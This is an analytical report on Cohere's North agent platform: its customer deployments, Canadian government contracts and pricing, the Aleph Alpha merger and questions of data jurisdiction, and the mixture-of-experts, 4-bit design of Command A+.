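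Before the project, CoreWeave's support engineers gathered the background to each problem by hand, asked the customer for missing details and filed a request through a separate portal, FreshDesk. Now the customer reports the problem in Slack, and an engineer starts a North agent there. The agent looks up the customer's region, computing cluster and other details in CoreWeave's records and fills in a ticket, which the engineer corrects and confirms. CoreWeave's own automation then opens a discussion channel and adds the teams that North recommends. A second North agent searches CoreWeave's documentation and reviews of past problems for a likely solution.

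This is a sensible first job for an agent because an engineer checks the ticket before it goes any further, and a bad suggestion from the second agent wastes some time but doesn't change anything on a customer's machines.

CoreWeave's average time to resolve a problem fell from 4–8 days to 2–5 days, a drop of about 42% between the midpoints. Cohere attributes this to "improved internal procedures coupled with North automation", so North's own share is unknown. Removing the FreshDesk step could have saved time without any language model. Handling some tickets under the new procedure without the agents could have separated the two effects, but the case study includes no such comparison. It also leaves out how many engineers and tickets were involved, and whether the problems were equally difficult in both periods.

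The other results are weaker. Cohere reports that more problems reached the right team but gives no figure. Customer satisfaction scores "continued" at 4.9 to 5.0 for most tickets, presumably out of 5, so they had almost no room to improve. In the same case study, Cohere credits the project with "stronger customer satisfaction", which those scores don't support.

CoreWeave runs North in its own data centres, and Cohere says that sensitive customer data never leaves them. That can be true of the records North searches, but customers report their problems through Slack, which runs on outside servers. Some of what North looks up probably reaches Slack too, because the engineers receive North's suggestions there.

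CoreWeave is also an unusual customer. It already has GPUs and engineers to run them, while most organisations would have to find both, so few should expect to match its 90 days. And it sells computing to Cohere, which gives it a reason to speak well of North, though not necessarily to invent figures. Hemmadi, a reporter at the Canadian business news site The Logic, wrote in *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal* (2025) that the C$240 million Ottawa committed to Cohere pays for capacity in a data centre that CoreWeave was building in Canada.

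### A bank, a hospital billing company and two technology companies

The Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) was buying North for its staff during the limited release, according to The Logic's *Cohere launches AI agent-builder system for businesses, starting with RBC*. BetaKit reported in August 2025 that RBC and Cohere had since adapted the platform into North for Banking, which the bank runs in its own facilities.

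RBC's only public account of its results is a sentence from Foteini Agrafioti, its chief science officer, in Cohere's *AI for business that turns complexity into clarity*. She says the bank is "pleased with our results to date" and would welcome using the platform across the whole company, which suggests that it had not yet done so. She doesn't say how many people use it or how much time or money it has saved. RBC aims to get up to C$1 billion in value from AI by 2027, according to WatersTechnology's *RBC’s partnership with GenAI vendor Cohere begins to bear fruit*. But that target covers all the bank's work with AI, in which it has invested for a decade, so meeting it would reveal little about North.

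Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available* lists LG CNS, a South Korean IT services company, among the businesses that had used North to deploy agents by August 2025. LG CNS had installed the platform internally. The article gives no task, number of users or result, so it doesn't show whether the deployment helped anyone.

Ensemble Health Partners manages billing for American hospitals, which includes working out what insurers owe and contesting refused claims. In June 2025, it launched a platform for this work that it had developed with Cohere, and called it the first use of North in healthcare (Ensemble, 2025). The platform could reach many hospitals, since Ensemble serves more than 30 health systems according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ensemble partners with Cohere to build first RCM-native large language model*, but that figure counts Ensemble's clients, not the hospitals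 using North's agents.

In March 2026, Ensemble (2026) announced that it and Cohere would build a specialised model for hospital billing. It argued that most AI tools give a general model the billing rules in every prompt, which raises costs, strains the model with long inputs and eventually limits accuracy.

Suppose the relevant rules take up 20,000 tokens and an agent calls the model ten times to process one claim. The model then reads 200,000 tokens of rules per claim, on top of the claim itself. Caching the repeated text makes this cheaper, but the rules still take up space in the prompt that could hold the patient's records. Training a model on the rules avoids much of that repetition, but when insurers change their rules, retraining a model is much harder than updating a prompt.

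Constellation Research also lists Second Front Systems, which develops software for American government departments, as a user. The company is documented mainly as a distributor. Hemmadi reported that it had agreed to offer Cohere's tools through a platform that helps software developers show they meet the US Defense Department's requirements. The agreement gives Cohere a way to reach military customers, but it isn't evidence that any of them bought North.

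### What governments have signed and bought

Governments publish more than companies do about their dealings with Cohere, including prices. But most of the agreements that got news coverage were memorandums of understanding, which involve no purchase.

| Date | Government body | Agreement | Contract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | United Kingdom | Memorandum on exploring uses of AI | – |
| August 2025 | Government of Canada | Memorandum on testing and exploring Cohere's products | – |
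| November 2025 | Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department | One-year licence for Command A | C$339,000 |
| March 2026 | Shared Services Canada | One-year licences for North | C$1,356,000 |
| March 2026 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) | One-year licences for North | C$949,200 |
| June 2026 | Quebec | Memorandum on exploring uses of AI | – |

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) states a "shared intent" to work together and lists healthcare, finance, defence and national security among the possible areas. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reported a Canadian memorandum at the same time, but two federal ministers formally signed one on 19 August, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate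 world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The signed memorandum covers the use of AI in the public service and the export of Canadian AI.

By then ISED was trying North. Cohere had demonstrated the platform there at a full-day workshop in May 2025, and the department's IT staff tested it for a possible pilot. Hemmadi found in *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push* (2025) that they were also trying a competing platform developed in-house. In July, Gomez told him that the public sector was "not a huge piece of our business at present".

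The first contract the government disclosed was for Cohere's Command A model, not North. In *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* (2026), Hemmadi reported that Shared Services Canada had added Command A to CANChat, the government's own chat assistant. CANChat had about 11,500 users in 20 departments, but they could choose among several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, so the number who used Cohere's model may have been lower.

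The larger purchases, by ISED and Shared Services, came in March 2026. The two contracts cover up to 3,400 North licences and cost C$2.3 million in total, according to *Quebec to explore using Cohere's AI tools in public service* (Hemmadi, 2026). ISED's contract covers up to 1,400 users, about a quarter of the department's 5,900 employees. The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* record for the Shared Services contract doesn't name North, but the amount it lists accounts for the rest of the C$2.3 million.

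The contracts also make it possible to work out a price, which Cohere doesn't publish. In the Government of Canada's *Contract Details* for ISED, the total is C$949,200, or C$678 for each of 1,400 users. At the same price, C$1,356,000 buys 2,000 licences, which brings the total to 3,400. C$678 equals C$600 plus 13%, the rate of Ontario's sales tax, so the price before tax appears to be C$600 per user per year, or C$50 a month.

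Tax also seems to explain a discrepancy in the official figures. The award notice, CanadaBuys' *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*, lists the same contract at C$965,790. That is 1,400 times C$600 plus 14.975%, the combined sales tax rate in Quebec, where the contracting office is. The contract covers licences, maintenance and support, so any computing capacity North needs would cost extra.

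Officials have described the scale of this purchase differently. In *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (Hemmadi, 2026), a spokesman for the AI minister called ISED's rollout "a real-world, at-scale deployment" and listed its uses as search, summarising, drafting, decision support and automation. In June, Hemmadi reported that officials at ISED, Shared Services and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, would test the software. A one-year licence for part of a department seems closer to a large pilot than a full deployment. Neither report gives the number of people who actually use North or any results.

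The government awarded both contracts without a competition. A Shared Services spokesman told Hemmadi that North was "the only fully Canadian-developed agentic AI solution" that met the government's operational and sovereignty requirements. This reasoning combines sovereignty with support for domestic suppliers, which the government's own framework on digital sovereignty treats as separate goals. The contracts show that Ottawa wanted a Canadian product and found North acceptable, but not that North did better than Microsoft Copilot, which many federal employees already have.

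Both contracts run out in March 2027. If the departments renew them at the same size or larger after a year of use, and do so on merit, that will be better evidence than the original purchase. Patrick Pichette, who heads the new federal agency for speeding up the public service's use of AI, was a Cohere director until he took the job. A year earlier he had urged the government to declare Cohere a national champion. In November 2026 he told members of parliament that he had cut his ties with the company and that his agency's chief operating officer would handle decisions about it (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*).

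Quebec has so far agreed only to workshops and discussions with Cohere. Its memorandum of 9 June 2026 has no financial implications and is not a contract, according to *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* (McLauchlan, 2026). McLauchlan suggests that the province may want to define its needs before buying anything, since it was being criticized at the time for cost overruns on health software.

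Cohere's best documented defence and intelligence customer is the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's agency for electronic intelligence and cyber security. Hemmadi obtained a government memo showing that the agency had a contract with Cohere by October 2024. That was three months before North's limited release, so the contract almost certainly began with Cohere's models rather than North. A later memo shows that the agency was still working with Cohere in May 2025, but officials removed the details before releasing it. Cohere has also formed partnerships with the defence contractors Hanwha, Saab, Thales and TKMS, but these don't establish that any armed force uses North.

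### Getting beyond a demonstration

Frosst, a Cohere executive, told BetaKit in August 2025 that business customers had struggled to get past the demonstration stage, mostly because of the cost of deployment. He said that North had cut the time to set up a new customer from months to weeks. Zhang, another Cohere executive, had said earlier that year that some customers couldn't show enough return to justify their spending on AI.

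Elliott Choi, Cohere's director of product, told BetaKit that it is hard to attribute a financial return to North because employees use it for so many different tasks. That is a fair explanation for a general office assistant, since nobody records how long each memo takes to write, but it is weaker for work that organisations already measure. Support desks track how long tickets stay open, and billing companies track how many claims insurers refuse.

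Some customers also delay using agents after they have the software. The security company HiddenLayer has agents that read untrusted material from marketing, engineering and security operations, where an attacker could hide instructions. *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* (Kerner, 2026) quotes a statement from HiddenLayer's chief technology officer, Jacob Rideout, that his team turned these agents on only "once we could see and control what the agents were doing". Cohere supplied the statement to promote North 2, released on 5 October 2026, which adds spending limits and detailed monitoring. Cohere gave Kerner no performance results for North 2, and its vice-president for AI products, Paul Teyssier, said that applications are harder to benchmark than models.

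A small survey in Kerner's article suggests that North has far fewer users than its main competitors. Of 61 respondents who named one main platform for running agents in July 2026, 41% chose Microsoft, 28% Anthropic's Claude, 10% the developer toolkit LangChain and 7% OpenAI. That leaves about nine people for all other suppliers, including Cohere. The result is only a rough indication, because the respondents volunteered and may not be typical, and staff in air-gapped government offices are unlikely to fill in such surveys.

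### Which lessons reached Command A+

Cohere says its work on North led it to aim for a single model that is simpler to deploy, can run locally and combines the abilities of the separate Command models. In Cohere's tests inside North, Command A+ did better than Command A Reasoning at answering questions from connected files, analysing spreadsheets and using information from earlier conversations.

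The best public evidence in favor of combining Cohere's models comes from CANChat, which isn't a North deployment. Hemmadi reported that Shared Services Canada recommended Command A for writing text and running agents, but Gemini for tasks with images and GPT-5 for multi-step research. Cohere had separate models for images and reasoning, but the department was paying for only one copy of Command A, so a government that wanted a sovereign assistant was sending some of its employees' work to American models. A single Cohere model that could do all three jobs would address that problem.

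CoreWeave valued North partly because it could use different models for different tasks, and Ensemble wanted a model of its own. Cohere's *North 2* announcement also promotes the option for customers to bring their own models. Large customers therefore seem to have wanted a choice of models at least as much as a single one. Command A+ is compatible with this preference, since a customer can host it as a general model and add a specialised one where useful.

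RBC and CoreWeave both run North on their own premises, which fits Cohere's emphasis on local deployment. Cohere had that priority before these customers deployed North. Command A already ran on two GPUs in March 2025, five months before North went on general sale. The deployments may have confirmed that customers cared about running models locally.

Memory and spreadsheets have the least support in the customers' accounts, none of which mentions either as a problem that North had to solve. The nearest example is CoreWeave's second agent, which consults reviews of past support problems, but searching a written archive is different from remembering an earlier conversation with the same employee. A bank like RBC probably wants help with spreadsheets, so Cohere may well have heard such requests in private.

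The federal contracts came too late to have had much influence on Command A+. The first began on 13 March 2026, 68 days before the model's release, and Cohere must have settled most of the design by then. ISED's tests in 2025 could have contributed, although they involved far fewer people than the contracts.

Private deployment also limits what Cohere can learn. The company says it can't see the data customers process on their own premises, so it can't search their conversations for common failures, as the operator of a hosted chatbot could if its terms allowed. It has to rely on what customers choose to report and what its engineers notice while installing the software. This feedback can show that hosting four models is a nuisance, but it is a poor way to find out how often an agent misreads a spreadsheet, which may be why Cohere had to build its own tests for that.

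Cohere would probably have combined its models even without North. GPT-5 and Gemini each already handled text, images and reasoning, and CANChat's users could switch to either from the menu that offered Command A.

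## April 2026: the Aleph Alpha merger and the question of whose law applies

On 24 April 2026, less than four weeks before it released Command A+, Cohere agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that had once hoped to rival OpenAI. Cohere stood to gain staff and government customers in Germany. The deal also raised a legal question for those customers about which governments could demand their data or stop the service if the software came from a Canadian company with American offices and a German partner.

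### Aleph Alpha and the terms of the deal

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Germany in 2019, the same year as Cohere. It began by building its own large language models. It later switched to helping companies and governments deploy AI, whoever had built the model, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. Andrulis had to step down as chief executive a few months before the deal, as The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reported.

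Accounts differ on how much model-building Aleph Alpha still did. Mukherjee and Pasquini of Reuters wrote that it had abandoned large language models, while ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* quotes its co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, as saying that it develops specialised ones for Europe. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes custom models for finance and healthcare, and a new method of splitting text into tokens that Aleph Alpha says copes better with unfamiliar languages. Both accounts can be true, because none of this work requires training a general model to compete with OpenAI's.

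Aleph Alpha probably couldn't have paid for such a model. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, puts its 2023 revenue at under €1 million. That figure is old and second-hand, but even several times as much would not have covered a large training run. But Aleph Alpha's customers included Deutsche Bank, SAP, Bosch and many public bodies in the European Union. Cohere had the models and wanted more customers of that kind.

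The April agreement valued the combined company at about $20 billion and gave Cohere's shareholders roughly 90% of it and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. A person familiar with the deal told BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, which fits that ownership split better than "merger" does. According to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*, the same person said Cohere would stay majority Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled and would keep its intellectual property in Canada.

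In April the plan was for a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany. By 16 September, when the companies signed a definitive agreement, Cohere was describing dual headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. The combined company would have more than 1,000 employees. Gomez would remain chief executive, and Scheer would become chief operating officer once the deal closed.

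The deal still needed final regulatory approvals in September. Stan reported that it had not closed by 5 October, and Cohere does not seem to have announced a closing since. The two companies were therefore probably still separate in early December 2026.

### Schwarz Group's several roles

Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, was already an investor in Aleph Alpha and a customer. As part of the April deal, it promised to invest in Cohere too. It also owns STACKIT, a cloud provider that will supply the combined company with computing capacity, according to CFi.CN. Schwarz Group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips.

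STACKIT gives Cohere European computing capacity, which it needs because it has no data centres of its own and the largest cloud companies are American. The arrangement also leaves Cohere relying on one group, Schwarz, for money, computing capacity and some of its business. If STACKIT raised its prices, Cohere would be negotiating with one of its main investors. Schwarz has a good reason to keep Cohere financially healthy, since it needs tenants for a data centre that size. Customers can avoid most of this dependence on Schwarz by running Cohere's software elsewhere.

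### What the CLOUD Act reaches

Much of the European worry about American suppliers concerns the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American prosecutors had a warrant for them, Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court sided with the company. Congress passed the act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule.

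Under the Act, a company that provides communication or remote computing services must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. Investigators need a warrant, court order or subpoena, and for the contents of messages they normally need a warrant based on probable cause. The Act doesn't give them bulk access to a provider's servers or oblige a provider to decrypt data.

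An American order for a customer's data therefore applies only if the provider is under US jurisdiction and controls the data.

Being Canadian does not settle the first test in Cohere's favour. The US Justice Department holds that a foreign company can come under American jurisdiction if it has enough contact with the country. Cohere has offices in New York and San Francisco and sells to American companies such as CoreWeave and Ensemble, so an American court would probably claim authority over it, at least for data connected with that business. Data that a French ministry had entrusted to Cohere's Canadian company is a harder case, and could depend on details such as whether staff in New York can log in to the system.

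The second test depends on how the customer runs the software. On Cohere's hosted platform, Cohere or its cloud provider handles the customer's data and so has data it could hand over. In a private deployment, Cohere normally doesn't hold any of the customer's data.

The Act also allows the United States to make agreements with other countries that remove legal obstacles to answering each other's orders. The United States and Canada announced in 2022 that they were negotiating one. A European customer that chooses Cohere because it isn't American has reason to follow those talks. Canadian courts can also order companies in Canada to produce data, and a Canadian order is as foreign to a German ministry as an American one.

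### One ministry, three places to run North

Suppose a German transport ministry uses North to search its procurement files, and American prosecutors who are investigating one of the ministry's suppliers for bribery want to see those files.

If the ministry runs North on its own servers, an order to Cohere would produce nothing, because Cohere has no copy of the ministry's data. The ministry isn't a provider under the CLOUD Act, and as part of a foreign state it has immunity from most American court orders. This protection weakens if the ministry sends Cohere a debugging log that contains employees' questions, or connects North to a model in Model Vault, Cohere's managed service, because Cohere or its host would then hold some of the text, at least briefly. A German carmaker with a factory in Alabama would be less protected than the ministry, because an American court could order the carmaker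 itself to produce files, regardless of Cohere's nationality.

In the second case, the ministry rents machines from STACKIT and installs North on them itself. Cohere still has no copy of the ministry's files. STACKIT holds the machines, but it is a German company, and prosecutors would have difficulty bringing it before an American court. Its owner has some exposure to American courts because Lidl has supermarkets in the United States, but the company that runs them has no control over the files of STACKIT's customers. If the ministry instead paid Cohere to run North on STACKIT's machines, Cohere's staff might be able to reach the files, and Cohere's American offices would be relevant again to whether an American court could demand them.

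The third choice is an American cloud, such as Amazon's data centres in Frankfurt. Amazon is clearly under US jurisdiction and has the files on its machines. If the ministry encrypts its stored files with keys that only it holds, Amazon can hand over only unreadable data. But a language model needs readable text, so the files are exposed in the computer's memory while North works on them. Some processors can also keep memory encrypted. That protects the files from the cloud company, but the ministry then has to trust the chipmaker, which is usually American too.

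Using an American cloud also exposes the ministry to a shutdown. If US sanctions covered the ministry, Amazon would have to stop serving it. The ministry could move its copy of the software elsewhere only if it had other GPUs ready. The software would keep running if it were hosted on the ministry's own servers, and probably also if it were hosted on STACKIT.

In all three cases the prosecutors could ask Germany for help under the two countries' legal assistance treaty. A German authority would then decide whether to release the files. A sovereign set-up can at most leave that decision with Germany, so it can't make the files immune from every investigation.

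### The EU's proposed test of ownership

The European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make ownership a formal condition for some government work. The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026. It was still a proposal on 18 November, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), and both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to approve it.

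The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) argues in its explanatory text that Europe depends too much on foreign providers. EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies have over 70% of the market.

The European Commission's earlier procurement framework scored suppliers on eight objectives. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act instead sets four "assurance levels" for cloud services, and a provider must meet all the criteria for a level to qualify for it. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list these criteria.

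| Level | Can a company outside the EU control the provider? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Provider, infrastructure and customer data are in the EU |
| 2 | Yes, if the provider can prevent foreign access to data and foreign disruption of the service | Staff and technical support are in the EU |
| 3 | Only if the Commission has approved the controlling company's country | Staff are EU citizens, and foreign-controlled companies provide no support |
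| 4 | No | As level 3, and nobody outside the EU controls the software's development |

Providers could certify themselves for level 1. The higher levels require an independent audit, repeated every year.

Nearly all cloud services for public bodies would have to reach level 1. Law enforcement authorities could buy only services at level 2 or above, and member states would use risk assessments to decide where else to require the higher levels. A public body could make an exception if no adequate recognised service existed or if the cost was disproportionate. The levels would not bind private companies at first, but in WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the levels to become a wider reference point.

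The proposal's first two levels allow foreign control of the provider. Level 3 would exclude American providers unless the Commission approves the United States, and level 4 would exclude them entirely. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) therefore exaggerates in claiming that no American provider could legally meet the proposal's standards. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) criticise the act because level 2 still leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American providers. They put about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1, where the act would change little about who owns the provider.

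### Would Cohere qualify?

Whether Cohere needs an assurance level depends on what it is selling, because the levels apply to cloud computing services. A ministry that installs North on its own servers is probably not buying a cloud service, in which case Cohere would not need one.

Another part of the act would still affect that sale, because it would require public bodies buying innovative AI systems to give bidders some credit for contributing to Europe's AI industry. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington on Inside Global Tech, notes a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. Aleph Alpha's research in Heidelberg should earn Cohere some of those points. This benefit of the merger is modest, but more definite than the claim to have become a transatlantic company.

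If Cohere runs the service itself, as it does with Model Vault, it becomes a cloud provider and the levels apply. Level 1 looks achievable through a German subsidiary with machines in the EU. Level 2 would take more work. Technical support would have to come entirely from within the EU, which Aleph Alpha's staff could make possible. Cohere would also have to show that neither the Canadian parent nor any government outside the EU could access the data or interrupt the service. Any subcontractor involved in providing the service must pass the same test, so STACKIT would be easier to justify as a host than Amazon.

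Cohere would fail the ordinary ownership test for level 3. EU law defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through others, and Cohere's existing shareholders will hold about 90% after the merger. Later investment from Schwarz changes the proportions but probably not the result. If European investors bought a fifth of the enlarged company, the stake held by Aleph Alpha's former shareholders would fall to 8%, and Europeans would own only 28% even if all of those shareholders were European.

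Auditors would examine rights to appoint directors, vetoes and commercial ties as well as the percentages. A second headquarters in Berlin would matter little if shareholders elsewhere could still decide what the company does. In its September press release, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". A German veto over closing European services, for example, would be useful evidence for level 2, but it wouldn't remove the Canadian control that rules out level 3.

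The remaining route to level 3 is for the Commission to approve Canada as an "associated" country. Canada at least partly meets the data protection condition, because the EU has recognised its privacy law for commercial organisations as adequate since 2001. Other conditions are harder to judge. An associated country may not force cloud providers to apply its sanctions unless EU or national law accepts those sanctions as legitimate, and Canada's sanctions do not always match Europe's. It must also give European companies equal access to public contracts for cloud services. Canada's trade agreement with the EU opens much of its procurement, but Ottawa bought North without a competition, partly because it was fully Canadian. Although such purchases help Cohere in Canada, they could weaken its case for level 3 with the Commission.

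Cohere could also take part in a level 3 service without qualifying itself if it only supplied the software and STACKIT ran North, because STACKIT would then be the provider. Level 3 allows foreign software if the provider blocks remote features that could disrupt it, has the security-relevant parts audited, and keeps a plan for replacing the software. STACKIT would have to support North without Cohere's help, because level 3 bars foreign-controlled companies from providing support. As the draft is worded, Cohere would probably not count as a subcontractor if it never needed access to sensitive information.

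This would not work at level 4, where no foreign company may control the design or maintenance of the software. For North to qualify, an independent European company would have to take over its development. An open model might qualify more easily, because STACKIT could maintain its own version under the licence.

### How much the supplier's nationality matters

A customer with its own copy of the weights has good reason to care less about any of this. A court in Toronto or Washington can't recall that copy from a server in Germany, and the model will give the same answers after a merger, a sanctions order or the supplier's bankruptcy. Cohere similarly argues that sovereignty depends on control over deployment and operation as well as the location of data. On this view, the EU's ownership test can wrongly favor a German supplier that keeps customers' files on its own servers over a Canadian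 supplier with no access to them, even though the German supplier's servers give foreign investigators and hackers a target.

If possession of the weights is what counts, though, a ministry could just as well install an open-weight model from the United States or China. Aleph Alpha had built its later business on being able to use any company's model. Cohere can't easily tell customers that a supplier's nationality is secondary and also that they should buy from Cohere because it is Canadian and soon to be partly German.

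The argument for caring about ownership is that customers still depend on Cohere after installation. North handles passwords and permissions and connects to dozens of other systems, so it will need security fixes for as long as anyone uses it, and customers rely on Cohere to write them. Models also become outdated quickly, so a ministry that stopped updating its copy in 2026 would soon have a much weaker tool than its neighbours. The European Commission's definition of effective control covers this kind of influence, including influence over security fixes and a product's long-term survival.

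Dutch authorities acted on a similar concern in May 2026, when they blocked the American company Kyndryl's €100 million purchase of Solvinity, the cloud provider that runs the Netherlands' digital identity system. They objected to the new owner, even though the servers and staff could have stayed where they were.

Aleph Alpha's history is evidence for both sides. Organisations that had chosen it as a German alternative to OpenAI saw it stop competing to build large models, part with its founder and agree to a Canadian takeover. Its owners and managers made those decisions without being forced to by a foreign court or government, which supports the view that ownership matters. But Aleph Alpha was still a German company when it stopped competing, so a rule requiring European control would not have kept its models up to date.

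Possession of the software seems to matter much more for keeping files confidential than the supplier's nationality does. Neither possession nor European ownership is enough to keep a service running for many years. The EU proposal requires a replacement plan for foreign software at levels 2 and 3, which is probably more useful than either, provided that customers test it. Such a plan would be sensible for European software too.

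### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

The proposed act excludes hardware from all four levels, so a cloud service could reach level 4 while running entirely on American chips. This avoids a problem in the Commission's own tender, where dependence on foreign hardware made the top level unattainable in practice. Warso and Irion object that software and hardware dependencies are closely connected, and want the act to cover critical components too.

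Cohere does not plan to reduce this dependence by designing its own chips. Gomez told a Montreal conference in September that the company had plenty of other things it could do instead (Riehl, 2026, *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips*). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral were all exploring or developing their own chips. The decision is reasonable for a company of Cohere's size. Its customers buy their own hardware and want options, and a Cohere chip would still need a manufacturer, most likely TSMC in Taiwan.

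Nvidia is also a shareholder. According to Sacra, it invested in Cohere in 2023 and again in the funding round announced in October 2026. The investors' exact shares in that round are not public, according to a corrected German news report, *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026). A small stake would not give Nvidia control of Cohere under EU law or put customers' files in Nvidia's possession under the CLOUD Act. The stake could give Cohere a reason to favour Nvidia's products, although Cohere's support for AMD's chips suggests this influence has limits.

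Nvidia matters more as a supplier than as a shareholder. The United States decides which countries may buy its most advanced chips. If Washington restricted sales to Germany, a ministry's existing GPUs would keep running North, but the ministry could not easily replace them when they failed or buy more as use grew. Switching to AMD would not help, because the same American export rules apply to its chips.

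## May 2026: how Command A+ is built to run on two GPUs

A model that needs few GPUs suits customers that may have trouble buying more. Command A+ has 218 billion weights, almost twice as many as Command A, but can still run on as few as two Nvidia H100s. It also replaces the four separate models of 2025, which would have needed eight GPUs to stay loaded at once.

Two design choices let Command A+ run on two GPUs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 25 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces computation. All the weights must still be in memory because the next token may need different ones, but storing most of them in 4 bits each reduces the memory they take up.

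### Eight experts out of 128

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the text before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. In Command A+, Cohere divided the feed-forward part into 128 smaller networks called experts. Each token passes through eight of them, plus one shared expert that processes every token, according to Cohere's model card, *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*.

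The name "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns subjects to the experts in Command A+. The six specialist models that Cohere merged into Command A did each have a subject, such as code or mathematics. Command A+ selects experts separately for every token and in every layer that has them, so one question about parental leave will use a great many experts. VentureBeat's description of the model as sending each query to the networks best suited to it overlooks this token-by-token selection.

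A small component called the router chooses the experts for each token. In the code for Command A+ in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, the router gives each expert a raw score z and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It keeps the eight highest numbers and divides each by their sum, so that the eight shares add up to 1. The layer averages the eight experts' outputs, weighted by those shares, and combines the result with the shared expert's output.

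Suppose the router chose only two experts, with raw scores of 2 and 0. The sigmoid turns these into 0.88 and 0.50, which give shares of 64% and 36%. The more traditional softmax function would have given 88% and 12%. Softmax makes each expert's score depend on all the others, while the sigmoid scores each expert independently.

Routers tend to overuse some experts during training. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which makes the router choose it more often, and others may get hardly any. Cohere counters this by adding a bias to the experts' scores. In the usual version of this method, the training software lowers the bias of an overloaded expert and raises that of an underused one. Cohere also used "dropless" training, in which an expert processes every token routed to it, however many there are.

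Tokens are still spread very unevenly across the experts. Cohere's *Why MoE models get more from speculative decoding* (2026) reports measurements from one of the company's own models, which also picks eight experts from 128 and was probably an early Command A+. Some experts received up to ten times an even share of the tokens in their layer.

Command A+ keeps Command A's attention pattern of three sliding-window layers, which attend only to recent text, for every global layer. But it accepts at most 128,000 tokens of input, half of Command A's limit, and can generate up to 64,000. Customers may have to split very long documents that Command A could take whole.

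We can estimate the size of each expert from the published totals of 218 billion weights, 25 billion of them active for any one token. The router chooses 8 of the 128 experts for each token, and the other 120 hold the 218 − 25 = 193 billion inactive weights. Each expert therefore has about 1.6 billion weights across all layers, and the eight chosen experts have about 13 billion in total. The other 12 billion active weights, which include the attention layers and the shared expert, are used for every token.

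### Storing the experts in four bits

Cohere uses NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format, whose 16 codes represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Real weights are much smaller and more varied, so the format adds scale factors. Each group of 16 weights has its own scale factor, and each full table of weights has another, according to vLLM's *fp4 Quantization with NVFP4*.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.12. Dividing it by a scale of 0.02 gives 6, which the format can store exactly. Another weight in the group, 0.053, becomes 2.65. The nearest available value is 3, so the model uses 0.06 instead, an error of about 13%. Many of these errors cancel out when the GPU adds up thousands of products, but some remain.

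Cohere calls this version W4A4 because both the weights and the activations (the model's intermediate results) use 4 bits. Cohere applies 4-bit precision only to the experts. The attention layers and the key-value cache stay at full precision, here 16 bits. This adds relatively little memory, since the 128 experts hold about 94% of all the weights by the estimate above.

The remaining errors matter more for a model that reasons at length. A language model generates one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Suppose compression causes an average of one serious mistake per 10,000 tokens, and the model never corrects it. A 200-token answer would have about a 2% chance of containing a mistake, while a 20,000-token chain of reasoning would have an 86% chance. Models correct some of their own mistakes, so the true effect is weaker,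 but a short test could easily miss a problem that ruins long tasks.

Cohere's *Production-Ready W4A8* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to compress a model's weights to 4 bits with a standard method, which uses sample conversations to decide which weights need the most care. With samples of up to 2,000 tokens, quality in North fell noticeably, mostly on agent tasks that ran well past 20,000 tokens. Cohere switched to records of its own agents, up to 64,000 tokens long, but the results were still unsatisfactory. Much of that text was repeated templates and tool descriptions, which distorted the statistics. Leaving them out solved most of the problem. This is a more specific link between North and Cohere's model engineering than anything in the customers' accounts, although Cohere could have discovered the problem on its own installation of North.

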